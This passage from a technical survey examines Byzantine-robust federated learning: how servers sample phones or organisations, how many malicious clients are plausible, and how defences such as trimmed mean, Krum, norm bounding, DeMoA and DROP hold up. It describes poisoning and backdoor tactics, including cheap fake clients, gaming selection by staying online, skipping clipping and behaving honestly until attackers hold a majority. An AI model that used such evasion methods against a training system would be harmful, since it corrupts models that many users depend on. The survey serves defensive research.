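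Clients with unusual data lose the most. If two or three people in a cohort write differently from the others, their updates may differ from the rest in the same places as an attacker's would. Allouah and colleagues acknowledge that filtering can discard minority perspectives, and describe a trade-off between inclusivity and robustness. Tolerating more attackers makes this worse, and average accuracy, the usual measure of success, may not show the problem because it changes little when a model fails a small group.

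Yang, Shi and Li (2025), in *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning*, prove that the worst-case error without any attackers rises with the number of attackers a rule can tolerate. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, extend this to any number of attackers up to q. They analyse full participation, but their result for the aggregation step applies to any single round. If a round contains X attackers and the rule is built for q, the coefficient κ can't be lower than

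q/(n − X − q)

With X = q, this is the limit used in the last table. For 26 clients and q = 11, it is 2.75 in a round with 11 attackers, 0.92 in a round with three and 0.73 in a round with none. The guarantee improves when fewer attackers take part, but the limit never falls to zero, as it does for a plain average without attackers. Chen and colleagues also show that Krum, applied after neighbour averaging, comes within a constant factor of this limit. The constant is 84, so the formula describes how the error grows with q much better than it describes the size of the error.

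### Guessing too low or too high

All these calculations start from ρ, which the operator has to guess. Chen and colleagues prove that the error can grow without limit if q is below the true number of attackers. If q is too high, the error stays bounded but increases the further q is above the true number.

They tested both on CIFAR-10 with 16 clients, all of which took part in every round. The server used the trimmed mean, and any attackers sent random numbers. The table gives the percentage accuracy for each setting of q. Since CIFAR-10 has ten classes, random guessing would give an accuracy of about 10%.

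| Setting of q | No attackers, very uneven data | No attackers, similar data | Four attackers, very uneven data | Four attackers, similar data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6 | 80.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 62.3 | 79.5 | 12.9 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 53.0 | 79.6 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 3 | 51.9 | 78.3 | 11.5 | 25.7 |
| 4 | 48.5 | 77.9 | 54.6 | 75.8 |
| 5 | 47.3 | 77.7 | 49.8 | 75.8 |
| 6 | 45.3 | 77.9 | 47.7 | 74.4 |
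| 7 | 43.4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 74.0 |

With four attackers, setting q to three instead of four lowered accuracy by 43 percentage points on very uneven data and by 50 on similar data. Setting it to five lowered accuracy by about five points on uneven data and by almost nothing on similar data. An operator who is unsure how many attackers there are is better off setting q too high than too low, especially if the clients' data are alike.

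On very uneven data, the highest setting of q lowered the model's score by 22 points even when nobody attacked, and at that setting the model did no better without attackers than with four. Having no defence (q = 0) was still far worse under attack, since four attackers then lowered the score by about 56 points.

The experiment probably overstates the danger of setting the tolerance too low when a server samples its clients. Its four attackers exceeded a tolerance of three in every round. Under random sampling, attackers would exceed a slightly low tolerance only occasionally, and the rounds in between may repair some of the damage. But the experiment used a crude attack, and a cleverer one could do more harm even when the number of attackers stays within the tolerance.

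Under random sampling, an operator who misjudges the share of malicious clients will also misjudge the probability of exceeding the tolerated number. Suppose an operator expects 10% of a large population to be malicious, chooses 26 clients per round, and tolerates up to 11 malicious clients among them (q = 11). If the true share is 15%, attackers exceed the tolerance at least once in about 8% of 500-round runs. At 20%, they do so in about 69%. A modest margin in q can therefore compensate for a moderate underestimate of ρ, but not for a true share twice the expected one.

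The operator could plan for a higher share of attackers from the start, though the main drawback would be more communication. By the formula, planning for 20% takes about twice as many clients per round as planning for 10%, and 40% takes 23 times as many.

Chen and colleagues note that the theorem for sampled clients applies only when q/n is above ρ, so it doesn't cover a tolerance set exactly at ρ. Sampling requires a tolerance above the average number of attackers anyway, because a tolerance equal to the average would be exceeded in many rounds. Even an operator who knows ρ exactly therefore has to accept some of the loss in the table's lower rows.

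### Is the required participation too high?

Otsuka and colleagues object that the method needs participation rates too high for efficient communication. They add that it does not help once attackers form a majority, and that it remains vulnerable to attacks that push the model slightly in the same direction every round. Their own defence reuses stored updates from absent clients.

The objection about communication is weaker for larger systems, because the formula gives a number of clients and the total N only sets an upper limit on that number. With 10% malicious clients, a cohort of 26 is more than a quarter of a population of 100, 2.6% of a population of 1,000, and a negligible fraction of a system with millions of phones. Low participation rates are therefore a problem for this approach mainly when the population is small or the attackers' share is close to one half.

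Otsuka and colleagues tested a population of 25 clients, five of them malicious, with average participation of 10% and 50%. At 10%, a round has two or three clients on average, and no setting of q can protect a cohort that small for long. The general formula gives 57 clients when 20% are malicious, which is more than the whole population, so all 25 would have to take part.

A server that always selected 11 of the 25 clients would have an honest majority in every round, because the five attackers could never make up half of the cohort. In the experiment, the server used 50% participation but still drew a malicious majority within a few passes through the data, and two methods that applied a robust aggregation rule only to the current round's updates collapsed. This could happen because the server decided on each client separately, so the cohort size varied. Under that scheme, a malicious majority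 arises in about one round in 2,200. Fixing the cohort at 12 or 13 clients would have ruled it out with about the same average participation.

A server that can't control how many clients respond can wait until it has enough updates. Maric and Abbas simulated a system in which about six clients took part at a time. They found that skipping rounds with fewer than eight clients slowed training, while saving up updates until eight had arrived avoided most of the delay. However, with the 15% malicious clients in their simulation, attackers would supply at least half of eight updates about 2% of the time, so a server that relied on waiting would need to collect considerably more.

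Allouah and colleagues partly concede the weakness behind the complaint about small, repeated pushes. The term σ² in their residual error comes from noise in the honest updates, which makes malicious updates harder to detect. Clients could reduce this term by averaging their updates over many rounds, but in a large system the server selects each client too rarely for that to work. El Mrini and colleagues remove the term in their serverless system, where every honest node trains in every round and can keep such an average up to date.

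## How do deployed systems select clients, and how many attackers would they meet?

The formula for the number of attackers in a random cohort assumes that the server can pick any client at any moment. A company that trains a model on its customers' phones can't do that, because at any given time most phones are in use, on battery or away from Wi-Fi. The server has to choose among those that contact it.

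### Which phones can take part

*Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes the system that Google built for Android phones. A phone offers to train only while it is idle, charging and on an unmetered network such as Wi-Fi, and it stops if any of these conditions ends. It also needs at least 2 GB of memory and a recent version of Android. Apple's rules are similar, but the owner must also have opted in (Paulik, Seigel and colleagues, 2021, *Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization*). Meta also required phones to be idle, charging and on an unmetered network (Huba, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021, *Papaya*). *FLINT* (2023) describes a less strict platform, which adds federated learning to existing services. It doesn't require charging for small models but recommends a battery level above 80% for demanding ones.

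Such rules make participation depend on people's habits. In a mostly American population, Google saw four times as many phones taking part at the busiest time of day as at the quietest, since people tend to charge their phones at night. *FedScale* (2021), a benchmark that uses a week of activity records from 136,000 users, shows a similar daily cycle, with mostly short periods of availability. Participation also varies by country, because in some countries few people have an unmetered connection. Selection rules may also admit phones the operator didn't expect. *Applied Federated Learning* (2018), on search suggestions in Google's Gboard keyboard, reports that the project restricted training to phones set to American or Canadian English, but many of the phones that trained were in India and other countries where American English is a common default.

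### From available phones to a cohort

Google's server fills its rounds by reservoir sampling, which draws a fixed number of items at random from a stream of unknown length. To fill 100 places, it would accept the first 100 phones, then accept the 101st with probability 100/101, replacing a random earlier one, and continue in the same way. The draw is therefore uniform among the connected phones, but not among all phones. The hypergeometric formula still works for a single round if N and b count only the connected phones, although the operator doesn't know how many of those are malicious.

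Google found that 6% to 10% of selected phones drop out before finishing, so its server usually invites 130% of the number it needs and ignores the slowest. Slow phones often hold the most data. When Huba and colleagues tested this approach on a language model, discarding the slow phones' updates made the model about 50% worse, by a standard measure of prediction error, for the users with the most data.

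The same practice favours attackers, because a malicious client can skip the training and reply immediately. If 1,300 phones start and the server uses the first 1,000 updates it receives, an average phone's update has a 77% chance of being used. An immediate reply is almost certain to be used, so the attacker's update is about 1.3 times as likely to be used as an average phone's.

In Apple's system, each phone downloads a list of available tasks and picks one at random, using probabilities set by the server. The server accepts results until it has enough. Meta's system can run without rounds, with another phone starting when one finishes. In the main experiments, the server changed the model after every 100 new updates. The closest equivalent of a cohort is then a batch of 100 updates, and every batch would have to contain few enough attackers for a robust aggregation rule to tolerate.

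Both designs leave part of the selection to software on the phone. In Apple's, the phone runs the lottery, and in Meta's, it keeps the record of when it last took part. An attacker who only feeds false data to an intact phone could not bypass these checks, but one who has rewritten the software could ignore them unless the server has some other way to enforce them.

### How availability changes the attackers' share

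Suppose malicious clients check in w times as often as honest ones. For every 1 − ρ check-ins from honest clients there are then ρw from malicious ones, so the attackers' expected share of a round is

ρw / (ρw + 1 − ρ)

If 5% of clients are malicious and w = 4, this is 0.20/(0.20 + 0.95), or about 17%. The table gives other cases.

| Population share ρ | w = 1 | w = 2 | w = 4 | w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
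| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 1% | 2.0% | 3.9% | 9.2% |
| 5% | 5% | 9.5% | 17% | 34% |
| 20% | 20% | 33% | 50% | 71% |

As w increases, the chance that attackers make up at least half of a cohort grows much faster than their average share. In a cohort of 20 from a large population with 5% malicious clients, this happens about once in 88 million rounds if malicious clients are as likely to be selected as honest ones (w = 1), and about once in 1,200 rounds if they are four times as likely (w = 4).

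A value of four is plausible. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports how many phones took part when Google trained a Japanese keyboard model over 38 days. Of the 35.5 million phones that were available at some point, 8.5 million contributed. The server never gave work to 20.5 million, and 6.5 million received work but never finished it. The average contributing phone therefore took part about four times as often as the average available one. An attacker whose phones all did as well as the average contributor would have w ≈ 4. Phones that were available often, or at unpopular times, were more likely to be selected, so keeping the attacker's phones plugged in and on Wi-Fi might be enough.

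The formula also applies hour by hour. If attackers' phones are always online and the number of honest phones online varies fourfold over the day, as Google measured, a w of 1 at the busiest hour becomes 4 at the quietest. Rounds with unusually many attackers would then cluster at the same time each day.

### Limits on repeat participation

Google limits how often a phone can return, to protect privacy. In *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) wanted a formal guarantee that a model reveals little about any one user. Some methods derive part of that guarantee from sampling phones uniformly at random, which Google could not do because a phone's availability depends on its local conditions. The researchers instead chose a method that needs each phone to take part rarely and at long intervals. After each contribution, a timer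 on the phone kept it out for 48 to 144 hours, depending on the model.

The timer also caps w. The model for Spanish as used in Spain trained for 1,900 rounds, each with at least 6,500 phones from an estimated population of 4.21 million. Each phone contributed about 2.9 times on average, and the six-day timer limited it to three, so a phone that participated as often as possible would have had almost no advantage. For American English, with a two-day timer, the average was about 1.4 and the maximum seven, so such a phone could take part five times as often as the average one. These ratios are approximate because Google can only estimate the size of each population, and they hold only for phones that obey the timer.

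### What secure aggregation hides from the server

Under secure aggregation, each phone masks its update with random numbers that cancel when the server adds the updates together. In a simplified version, every pair of phones agrees on a secret number, which one of them adds and the other subtracts. Three phones with updates 3, 5 and 4 might send 15, 2 and −5. None of these numbers reveals the phone's real update, but they still add up to 12. The real protocol has extra steps that let the server recover the total when some phones drop out.

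Plain averaging still works because it needs only the total. The trimmed mean, Krum and clustering defences need the individual updates, so a server that sees only the total can't use them.

Google's implementation leaves room for a limited defense. The resources the protocol needs grow with the square of the number of phones, which in practice limits it to a few hundred at a time, so the server splits a large cohort into groups and then combines the group totals, which it can see. It could apply a median to those totals. But one attacker can spoil a group's total. In groups of 100, about 10% contain an attacker if 0.1% of phones are malicious, and 63% do if 1% are. Beyond about 0.7%, most groups contain an attacker, and the median no longer protects the result.

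These systems use secure aggregation less than its prominence in research suggests. Xu and colleagues used it for two of more than twenty Gboard models and found it notably slower, and Huba and colleagues note that Apple doesn't report using it. Even without secure aggregation, defences that rely on a client's past behaviour would have little history to use, because Google wants phones to take part anonymously and Apple's servers strip identifiers from the results they log.

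In the Gboard algorithm, the phone shortens its own update to a maximum length before sending it. An attacker who only poisons the data on the phone can't avoid this limit, but one who controls the software can skip the step, and under secure aggregation the server can't detect this.

In Google's newest system, phones no longer do the training. They encrypt their training examples and upload them once, and the training takes place in trusted execution environments, sealed-off areas of a server's processor whose contents the operator can't read. For the Japanese model, Daly and colleagues collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all evenly, so a phone no longer contributed to more rounds by being online more often. Because phones don't compute updates, a malicious phone can't falsify one and can only supply bad data. In principle, the program in the sealed environment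 could compare individual updates and apply a robust rule while still hiding them from the operator. However, the system's purpose is privacy, and its robustness against poisoning would need separate tests.

### How many malicious clients are plausible?

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) makes the best-known case that security research assumes far too many attackers. The four researchers, two of them at Google, compared the settings in earlier work on untargeted poisoning with those they consider practical for training on phones.

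| Setting | Earlier research | Practical range for phones |
|---|---|---|
| Clients in total | 50 to 100 | 1,000 to 10 billion |
| Clients per round | all | a small fraction |
| Malicious, data poisoning | 20% to 50% | at most 0.1% |
| Malicious, direct manipulation of updates | 20% to 50% | at most 0.01% |

One of their examples is Gboard, which has about a billion installations. An attacker with 25% of its clients would control 250 million phones. At their price of about $25 for a cheap phone, the hardware alone would cost more than $6 billion. Renting hijacked phones might be cheaper, but the attacker would still have to evade malware detection and keep up with frequent changes to the app. An attacker capable of that might prefer to steal passwords or commit bank fraud. An insider at the app's developer could perhaps control 10% or more of the clients, but would probably control the server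 too, in which case no aggregation rule would help.

The limit for manipulated updates (model poisoning) is lower because the attacker has to break into the phone's software, not just feed it false data.

Shejwalkar and colleagues based both limits on surveys and expert discussions, including at a Google workshop, rather than on a count of malicious phones. The limits are informed guesses about what an attack would cost, which depends on how many phones train a particular model. That number can be much smaller than the app's user base. Xu and colleagues estimate that about 830,000 phones were available for training in European Portuguese. One per cent of that is 8,300 phones, or roughly $200,000 at $25 each. The limit of 0.01% corresponds to 83 phones and about $2,000. The attacker would still have to break into the phones and keep them running, but a share that is unrealistic for Gboard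 as a whole may be feasible for one of its smaller languages.

The next table applies the practical limits to actual cohort sizes and compares the results with the four-in-ten cohorts used in *FLIP*. The Apple figures come from simulations in *Private Federated Learning In Real World Application* (Ji, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, 2025) for a model that chooses which app should answer a spoken request. In those simulations, 5,000 to 10,000 phones per round worked well.

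| System | Updates per round or batch | Attackers on average at 0.01% | At 0.1% | At a fixed 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gboard search suggestions, 2018 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 40 |
| Meta language model, 2021 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 40 |
| Gboard language models, 2023 | 6,500 | 0.65 | 6.5 | 2,600 |
| Apple app selection, 2025 | 5,000–10,000 | 0.5–1 | 5–10 | 2,000–4,000 |

Even with w = 10, a population share of 0.1% would mean only about 65 attackers among 6,500 phones. In cohorts of this size, attackers are practically never the majority, as the earlier example with 1,000 phones showed, but at least one is nearly always present. At a share of 0.1%, fewer than one round in 600 would have no attackers.

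### How much damage so few attackers do

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested these small shares on three datasets. They used 34,000 clients for FEMNIST, 1,000 for CIFAR-10 and 5,000 for Purchase, a collection of shopping records, and selected 25 or 50 of them per round. The data poisoners trained on examples with false labels. The model poisoners sent updates in a harmful direction and multiplied them by a very large factor when the server used plain averaging. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, that the paper's introduction reports for plain averaging.

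| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% malicious | Model poisoning, 0.01% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

They conclude that even plain averaging is highly robust in practice, which is hard to reconcile with a loss of nine or ten points on two of the three datasets. A later passage gives different losses for FEMNIST, about five points from data poisoning and two from model poisoning. The model-poisoning figures for CIFAR-10 and Purchase are also hard to interpret, because 0.01% of 1,000 clients is 0.1 of a client and 0.01% of 5,000 is 0.5.

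How they measured accuracy matters more than these discrepancies. They recorded the best accuracy the model reached in any round. With plain averaging, as they point out, a single model-poisoning update prevents all further learning. If three of the 34,000 FEMNIST clients are malicious and the server selects 50 per round, at least one attacker is selected within 500 rounds in about 89% of runs, and within the first 157 rounds in half of all runs. The reported accuracy would then mostly reflect how far training had got before the first attacker was selected. The measure is still relevant to an operator who tests every version of the model and could go back to the best one, but it doesn't show that training survives the attack.

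Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute the robustness to the many rounds that contain no attacker. This holds for their cohorts of 50 clients, where only one round in 200 contains an attacker if 0.01% of clients are malicious. With Gboard's 6,500 clients per round, nearly half of all rounds would contain one, and undefended averaging would probably fail within ten rounds. They did find that larger cohorts make model poisoning more damaging under plain averaging, but they list this as an exception to the rule that cohort size doesn't matter.

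The evidence for simple defences is much stronger. With the trimmed mean, Multi-Krum or norm bounding, which limits the length of each update, the attacks reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point at the practical shares of malicious clients, and in most settings also at 1%. In a longer test of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients malicious, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum were unaffected, and accuracy fell by less than five points under norm bounding. Norm bounding also takes far less computation than Multi-Krum, which compares every pair of updates.

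In the main data poisoning tests, each attacker trained on 20,000 to 50,000 false examples, while honest clients had about 20 examples each in FEMNIST and 50 in CIFAR-10. An even simpler measure, limiting how much data a client may use, removed most of the effect, and an uncompromised phone can enforce such a limit itself.

Shejwalkar and colleagues' claim that drop-outs affect honest and malicious clients equally, and therefore don't change the result, deserves more doubt than it has received. An attacker can keep a phone charging and connected, whereas figures from Daly and colleagues suggest that more than 40% of the phones that received work never completed any. This difference raises w above one. It hardly matters at the smallest shares of malicious clients, because 0.1% becomes 0.4% at w = 4, which is still within the range where the simple defences worked.

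The study covers only untargeted attacks, so its conclusions don't extend to backdoors. According to its appendix, simple label flipping can plant a backdoor despite advanced defences, although the same technique has no effect as an untargeted attack. Yoo and Kwak succeeded with two malicious updates in 200 rounds, but they used cohorts of ten, where one attacker supplies a tenth of the updates, compared with 0.015% in a cohort of 6,500.

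An attacker with many phones would have many chances to send an update. In the Spanish model's population, 0.01% is about 420 phones. Each could take part at most three times, but together they would send an update in roughly every second round. Single-shot experiments and experiments with the same four attackers in every round do not represent this pattern.

### What fake clients cost

The other main premise is that attackers can't create fake clients in large numbers. Shejwalkar and colleagues cite a 2019 news report that Facebook had shut down 5.4 billion fake accounts that year, and argue that a provider with millions of fakes should improve its checks on devices before it deploys federated learning.

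Houmansadr, a co-author of that study, later examined weaker checks. In *Fake or Compromised?*, Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) accept that Gboard and Siri can keep out fake clients on a large scale but suspect that apps built on third-party software may not. They assume that an attacker can buy control of a hijacked device, such as a traffic camera or a Wi-Fi router, for $1, and that one such device in 100 runs the targeted application. To get 100 compromised clients with real data, the attacker must therefore buy 10,000 devices for $10,000. To get 100 fake clients, the attacker can use any 100 devices, which cost $100.

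Fake clients have no real data, so their updates are cruder. The researchers therefore designed a hybrid attack, in which the attacker compromises a few real clients, trains an image generator on their data and gives its images to the fake clients. The next table shows by how many percentage points each attack lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 when 10% of all clients were malicious and the server sampled 25 clients per round. The population began with 1,000 real clients.

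| Rule | Accuracy without attack (%) | 112 fake ($112) | 1 compromised, 110 fake ($111) | 5 compromised, 106 fake ($500) | 100 compromised ($10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 76.1 | 27.0 | 42.5 | 42.6 | 43.0 |
| Norm bounding (stricter limit) | 78.9 | 26.3 | 29.4 | 34.1 | 37.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 83.7 | 39.8 | 54.2 | 55.8 | 55.8 |
| Multi-Krum | 83.4 | 1.3 | 35.2 | 47.8 | 49.3 |

Multi-Krum almost completely stopped fake clients that had no real data, but it failed once they had data from a single real client. Against the median and the trimmed mean, fake clients with that one client's data did nearly as much damage as 100 compromised clients, at about a ninetieth of the price. Chance in the sampling can't explain these losses, because with 10% malicious clients a cohort of 25 almost never has a malicious majority. The trimmed mean and Multi-Krum were even given the exact number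 of attackers in every round.

The damage depended heavily on the task. On FEMNIST, the median lost only 2.5 points to 10% fake clients, compared with 27 on CIFAR-10.

These results are consistent with those of Shejwalkar and colleagues, because the smallest malicious share that Mozaffari and colleagues tested was 5%, five times the 1% at which the simple defences still held up well. The two studies disagree only about which share a given system should expect, and that depends on how hard the system is to join. The low prices also reflect the small population. An attacker who wants to control 10% of all clients needs one fake for every nine real clients. That is about 111 fakes for 1,000 real clients, but more than 1.4 million for the estimated 13 million phones behind Gboard's American English model, which would cost over $1.4 million even at a dollar each.

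Device checks can make attacks harder still. In the system that *Project Florida* (2023) describes, a device must present a certificate about its hardware and software, backed by a service such as Google's Play Integrity, before it can join. Google and Apple have similar requirements. The checks are meant to exclude cheap fakes, including simulated phones, which one computer can run by the dozen. They don't check what the owner of a genuine phone types into it. Bonawitz and colleagues say their design doesn't address the concern that content farms could use large numbers of unmodified phones to steer a model.

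### Hospitals and banks

When a few organisations train a model together and all take part in every round, the ratio stays fixed without any artificial selection, as in the earlier example of ten hospitals. Shejwalkar and colleagues put the size of such groups at two to 100 members. The members' computers are well equipped and permanently connected, so there are no rules about charging, and the researchers assume that no member drops out. An experiment that fixes X at 2 and n at 10 exactly describes a group of ten hospitals in which the same two are malicious throughout.

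High percentages of malicious clients are also more plausible here, because each member is a large share of the group. One malicious hospital makes up 10% of a group of ten, and in a group of five the smallest possible malicious share above zero is 20%.

Shejwalkar and colleagues consider it unlikely that a member bank or hospital would manipulate its updates, because members have contracts with one another and use professionally maintained software. An outside attacker would have to break in and remain unnoticed throughout training, which is harder than stealing data once. This argument is based on incentives rather than incident data, and it is weaker where the members compete with each other.

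They therefore tested only the case in which some of the organisations' own customers or patients supply false data. The results were almost the same whether the dishonest users were spread over all the organisations or concentrated in a few, and plain averaging was sufficient in both cases. The test provides little evidence about a group in which one of the organisations is itself the attacker, which is the case where a robust rule with q = 1 or q = 2 could be useful.

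## Which defences can survive a round with a majority of attackers?

When attackers who act together outnumber the honest clients in a round, the server can't tell from the updates alone which group is honest. To survive such a round, a defence can limit how far any single round moves the model, or it can use data that the server trusts, what clients sent in earlier rounds, or votes from clients outside the cohort. Each of these approaches replaces the assumed bound on the share of attackers in each round with another assumption, and some of the new assumptions are hard to meet in large systems that sample their clients.

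### Limiting how far one round can move the model

Norm bounding is the simplest limit. The server chooses a maximum length τ and multiplies any longer update w by τ/‖w‖, which cuts its length to τ and keeps its direction. It then takes the plain average. Since no update is longer than τ, the average can't be either, so even a cohort of ten attackers can move the model by at most τ in one round. The server doesn't need to know how many attackers there are, and honest clients in later rounds can repair the damage.

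Late in training, honest clients may fail to outweigh an attacker, because their updates shrink as the model improves while the clipping threshold τ stays the same. Suppose τ is 1 and honest clients send updates of length 0.05. If nine of them push one way and a single attacker pushes the other way with length 1, the model moves by (1 − 9 × 0.05)/10 = 0.055 in the attacker's direction. A lower τ would prevent this but slow the early rounds, when honest updates are long.

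Repair also requires enough honest rounds. *LiD-FL* (Liu, Shan and colleagues, 2025) tested norm bounding with 21 of 35 clients malicious. A neural network trained on FEMNIST reached 78% accuracy when the attackers sent random noise, which largely cancels out in an average, but 6% or less under the other five attacks. This test is much harsher than an occasional majority round, because the attackers outnumber the honest clients in the whole population.

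Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once*, make the limit shrink as training settles down. Their server keeps a running estimate of the gradient, the list of slopes that shows how the model's error changes with each parameter. Training then goes as follows:

1. The server moves the model a small step in the direction that the estimate gives for reducing the error.
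2. In most rounds, it selects a small cohort. Each client works out its gradient at the old model and at the new one, using the same training examples, and sends the difference.
3. The server shortens every difference that exceeds a limit λ, combines the differences with a robust aggregation rule and adds the result to its estimate.
4. In a few rounds, chosen at random, the server selects a much larger cohort. These clients send complete gradients, and the combined result replaces the old estimate.

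In the main theorem, λ is 2L times the distance the model has just moved, where L caps how fast a client's gradient can change. An honest difference is at most L times that distance, so the server never shortens one unless clients compress their messages. A malicious difference is at most twice as long as the longest possible honest one, and this limit shrinks as the model's steps get smaller.

Malinovsky and colleagues prove that training converges even if the server selects only one client in each small round and that client may be malicious. A bad round does limited harm, but the harm stays in the estimate until the next large round replaces that estimate. So when large rounds are rarer, the theorem requires smaller steps, and the error left after long training on uneven data can be larger.

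The large rounds must be safe even if the server selects every attacker. If 40 of 100 clients are malicious and the aggregation rule tolerates 45%, a large round needs at least 89 clients (40/0.45). Data and Diggavi imposed a similar condition on every round, but here it applies only to the occasional large ones. If nine of every ten rounds use ten clients and the tenth uses all 100, the average is 19 clients per round.

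If 1% of ten million phones are malicious and the aggregation rule tolerates 40%, a round needs at least 250,000 phones to stay within that limit even if every malicious phone is selected. This requirement is stricter than necessary, since a far smaller random cohort would almost certainly have an honest majority.

Malinovsky's doctoral thesis, *Theoretical Foundations*, reports a test with 15 honest clients and five malicious ones, in which the server selected four clients per round. The hypergeometric formula gives a probability of about 25% that at least half the selected clients are malicious, and 3% that a strict majority are. Training converged steadily when the server limited the length of the differences and failed to converge when it didn't. Changing the limit had little effect. However, every client held the entire dataset, so the honest gradients agreed as closely as possible.

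The thesis also describes a simpler version that takes the plain average of the shortened differences in small rounds. When attackers are rare and the cohort is small, most rounds contain no attacker, and in those rounds a robust rule would only add error.

Otsuka and colleagues object that the method needs either large batches of examples or gradients over all of a client's data, which is inefficient for neural networks. The thesis partly addresses this with a version that uses a sample of the data in large rounds. For deep learning, Malinovsky and colleagues had suggested a momentum-based variant without a proof. When Otsuka and colleagues tested it, it survived rounds with a majority of attackers but usually ended with lower accuracy than their own method, and on uneven data it sometimes failed completely. They blame the shortening, which distorts honest updates if the limit is too low.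 Nobody knows L for a large neural network, so they had to find a limit by trial and error.

### Remembering what absent clients sent

The method that Otsuka and colleagues propose, DeMoA, uses one vector from every client in every round, including the clients that are absent. The vector is the client's momentum, a running total of its past gradients in which older ones count for less. It smooths out the noise from training on random examples. If s is the probability that the server selects a given client and α sets the weight of new gradients, a round has these steps:

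1. The server decides separately for each client whether to select it.
2. Each selected client multiplies its old momentum by 1 − αs, adds α times its new gradient and sends the result.
3. The server multiplies the stored momentum of each absent client by 1 − αs.
4. It applies a robust aggregation rule to all N momenta and moves the model accordingly.

If 20 of 100 clients are malicious, at most 20 of the 100 vectors the rule processes come from attackers, even when every participant in the current round is malicious.

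The fading in step 3 gives old information less influence. With α = 0.5 and s = 10%, a stored momentum loses 5% of its length per round and has about 36% left after 20 rounds. A more obvious design would shrink each momentum only when its client takes part. That gives the same result on average, but the amount of shrinking depends on chance, which adds noise.

The server's memory also helps attackers, because a malicious vector stays in the calculation until it fades or its sender returns. Attackers therefore influence many rounds in which the server selects none of them. DeMoA in effect returns the attackers' share of each round to their share of the population, as under full participation, so it removes the rounds without attackers as well as the rounds with a majority of them.

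Otsuka and colleagues tested five attacks and four aggregation rules with 25 clients, five of them malicious, and 10% participation. Attackers outnumber honest participants in about 7% of rounds in this setup. DeMoA had the highest final accuracy in most settings when combined with centered clipping, a rule that limits how far each update can pull the result from a reference point. It did poorly with some of the other rules, which they attribute to low participation and 20% attackers together exceeding what those rules can withstand. DeMoA also beat ordinary averaging and ordinary momentum in a test without attackers, so the stored vectors didn't reduce accuracy there.

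The theorem covers far fewer attackers than the experiments. For a typical aggregation rule and clients with similar data, Otsuka and colleagues give an example in which the malicious share must be below

1/(600(1 − s))

At 10% participation, the permitted share of attackers is 1/540, or about 0.19%. A system would need at least 541 clients before the theorem covered a single attacker, and the experiments had over 100 times the permitted share. The condition is already very strict at 10% participation, though Otsuka and colleagues call it mild because it hardly tightens further as participation falls towards zero. The theorem also assumes that all clients take part in the first round, so that the server starts with a momentum from each one.

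They acknowledge that they have not tested attacks designed to exploit the stored momenta. The closest of the five attacks they did test is one in which malicious clients copy an honest client.

Storage limits DeMoA to fairly small populations. ResNet-18, the network in the CIFAR-10 tests, has about 11 million parameters, so storing one client's momentum takes about 45 megabytes at four bytes per parameter, and storing a million clients' would take 45 terabytes. Phones that trained Gboard's model for European Spanish took part about three times in 1,900 rounds, so a typical stored momentum would also be hundreds of rounds out of date. The server would also have to recognise each returning phone and see its individual update, which anonymous participation and secure aggregation are meant to prevent. DeMoA is much better suited to a few dozen organisations that are sometimes offline than to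 phones.

### Excluding clients because of their record

DROP, the defence that Syros and colleagues developed, stores a single score for each client. Every score starts at zero. In each round, the server does the following:

1. It repeatedly merges the most similar updates into groups until two groups are left, and treats the smaller one as suspicious.
2. It adds a penalty to the score of every client in the suspicious group. It subtracts a reward from the scores of the other participants, but no score falls below zero.
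3. It averages the updates in the larger group, leaving out clients whose scores are too high. In the strictest version, any score above zero is too high.
4. It cleans the resulting model with a procedure called knowledge distillation.

When attackers are the majority in a round, the first step picks the wrong group, so attackers receive the reward and honest clients the penalty. The scores can correct this if such rounds are rare. Suppose each client takes part 100 times, the penalty and the reward are both one point, and the grouping is wrong ten times. An attacker collects 90 penalties and at most ten rewards, so its final score is at least 80. An honest client collects ten penalties but has 90 chances to remove them, so its score is usually zero or close to it.

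When attackers are later the majority in a round, the grouping favours them, but the server still rejects their updates because of their scores. It also rejects the honest updates as suspicious, so the round does no harm to the model but may contribute nothing to it.

The scores give no protection in the first few rounds, when no client has a record. Attackers who can communicate during training could also behave honestly until they outnumber the honest clients in some round, and attack only then. Their scores would be clean, and the defence would penalise the honest clients. None of the three backdoor attacks that Syros and colleagues tested works this way.

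The last step deals with backdoors that the grouping misses. The server trains a separate copy of the model to match the average output of the accepted clients' models on artificial images. A generator produces these images with the help of a small set of clean examples. The images don't carry the attacker's mark, so the copy should have little chance to learn the backdoor. The clean set can be as small as one client's data, but the server still has to obtain it.

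Syros and colleagues tested DROP on populations of 50 to 150 clients and sampled 20% or 50% of them at random each round, so the number of attackers varied between rounds. In their best-known result, the average attack success rate with DROP was 1.93% over ten combinations of learning rate, batch size and number of passes through the data. Without a defence, the rates were between 86% and 97%.

However, that result doesn't cover rounds with a majority of attackers, because it comes from CIFAR-10 with 20% of clients malicious, too few to form a majority in any cohort. The tests with 40% are more relevant because attackers have a majority in some rounds on all three datasets. The table gives the attack success rates in per cent.

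| Defence, 40% malicious | CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | EMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| Median | 99.1 | 99.7 | 99.8 |
| Multi-Krum | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.3 |
| Grouping and scores only | 0.8 | 99.7 | 0.8 |
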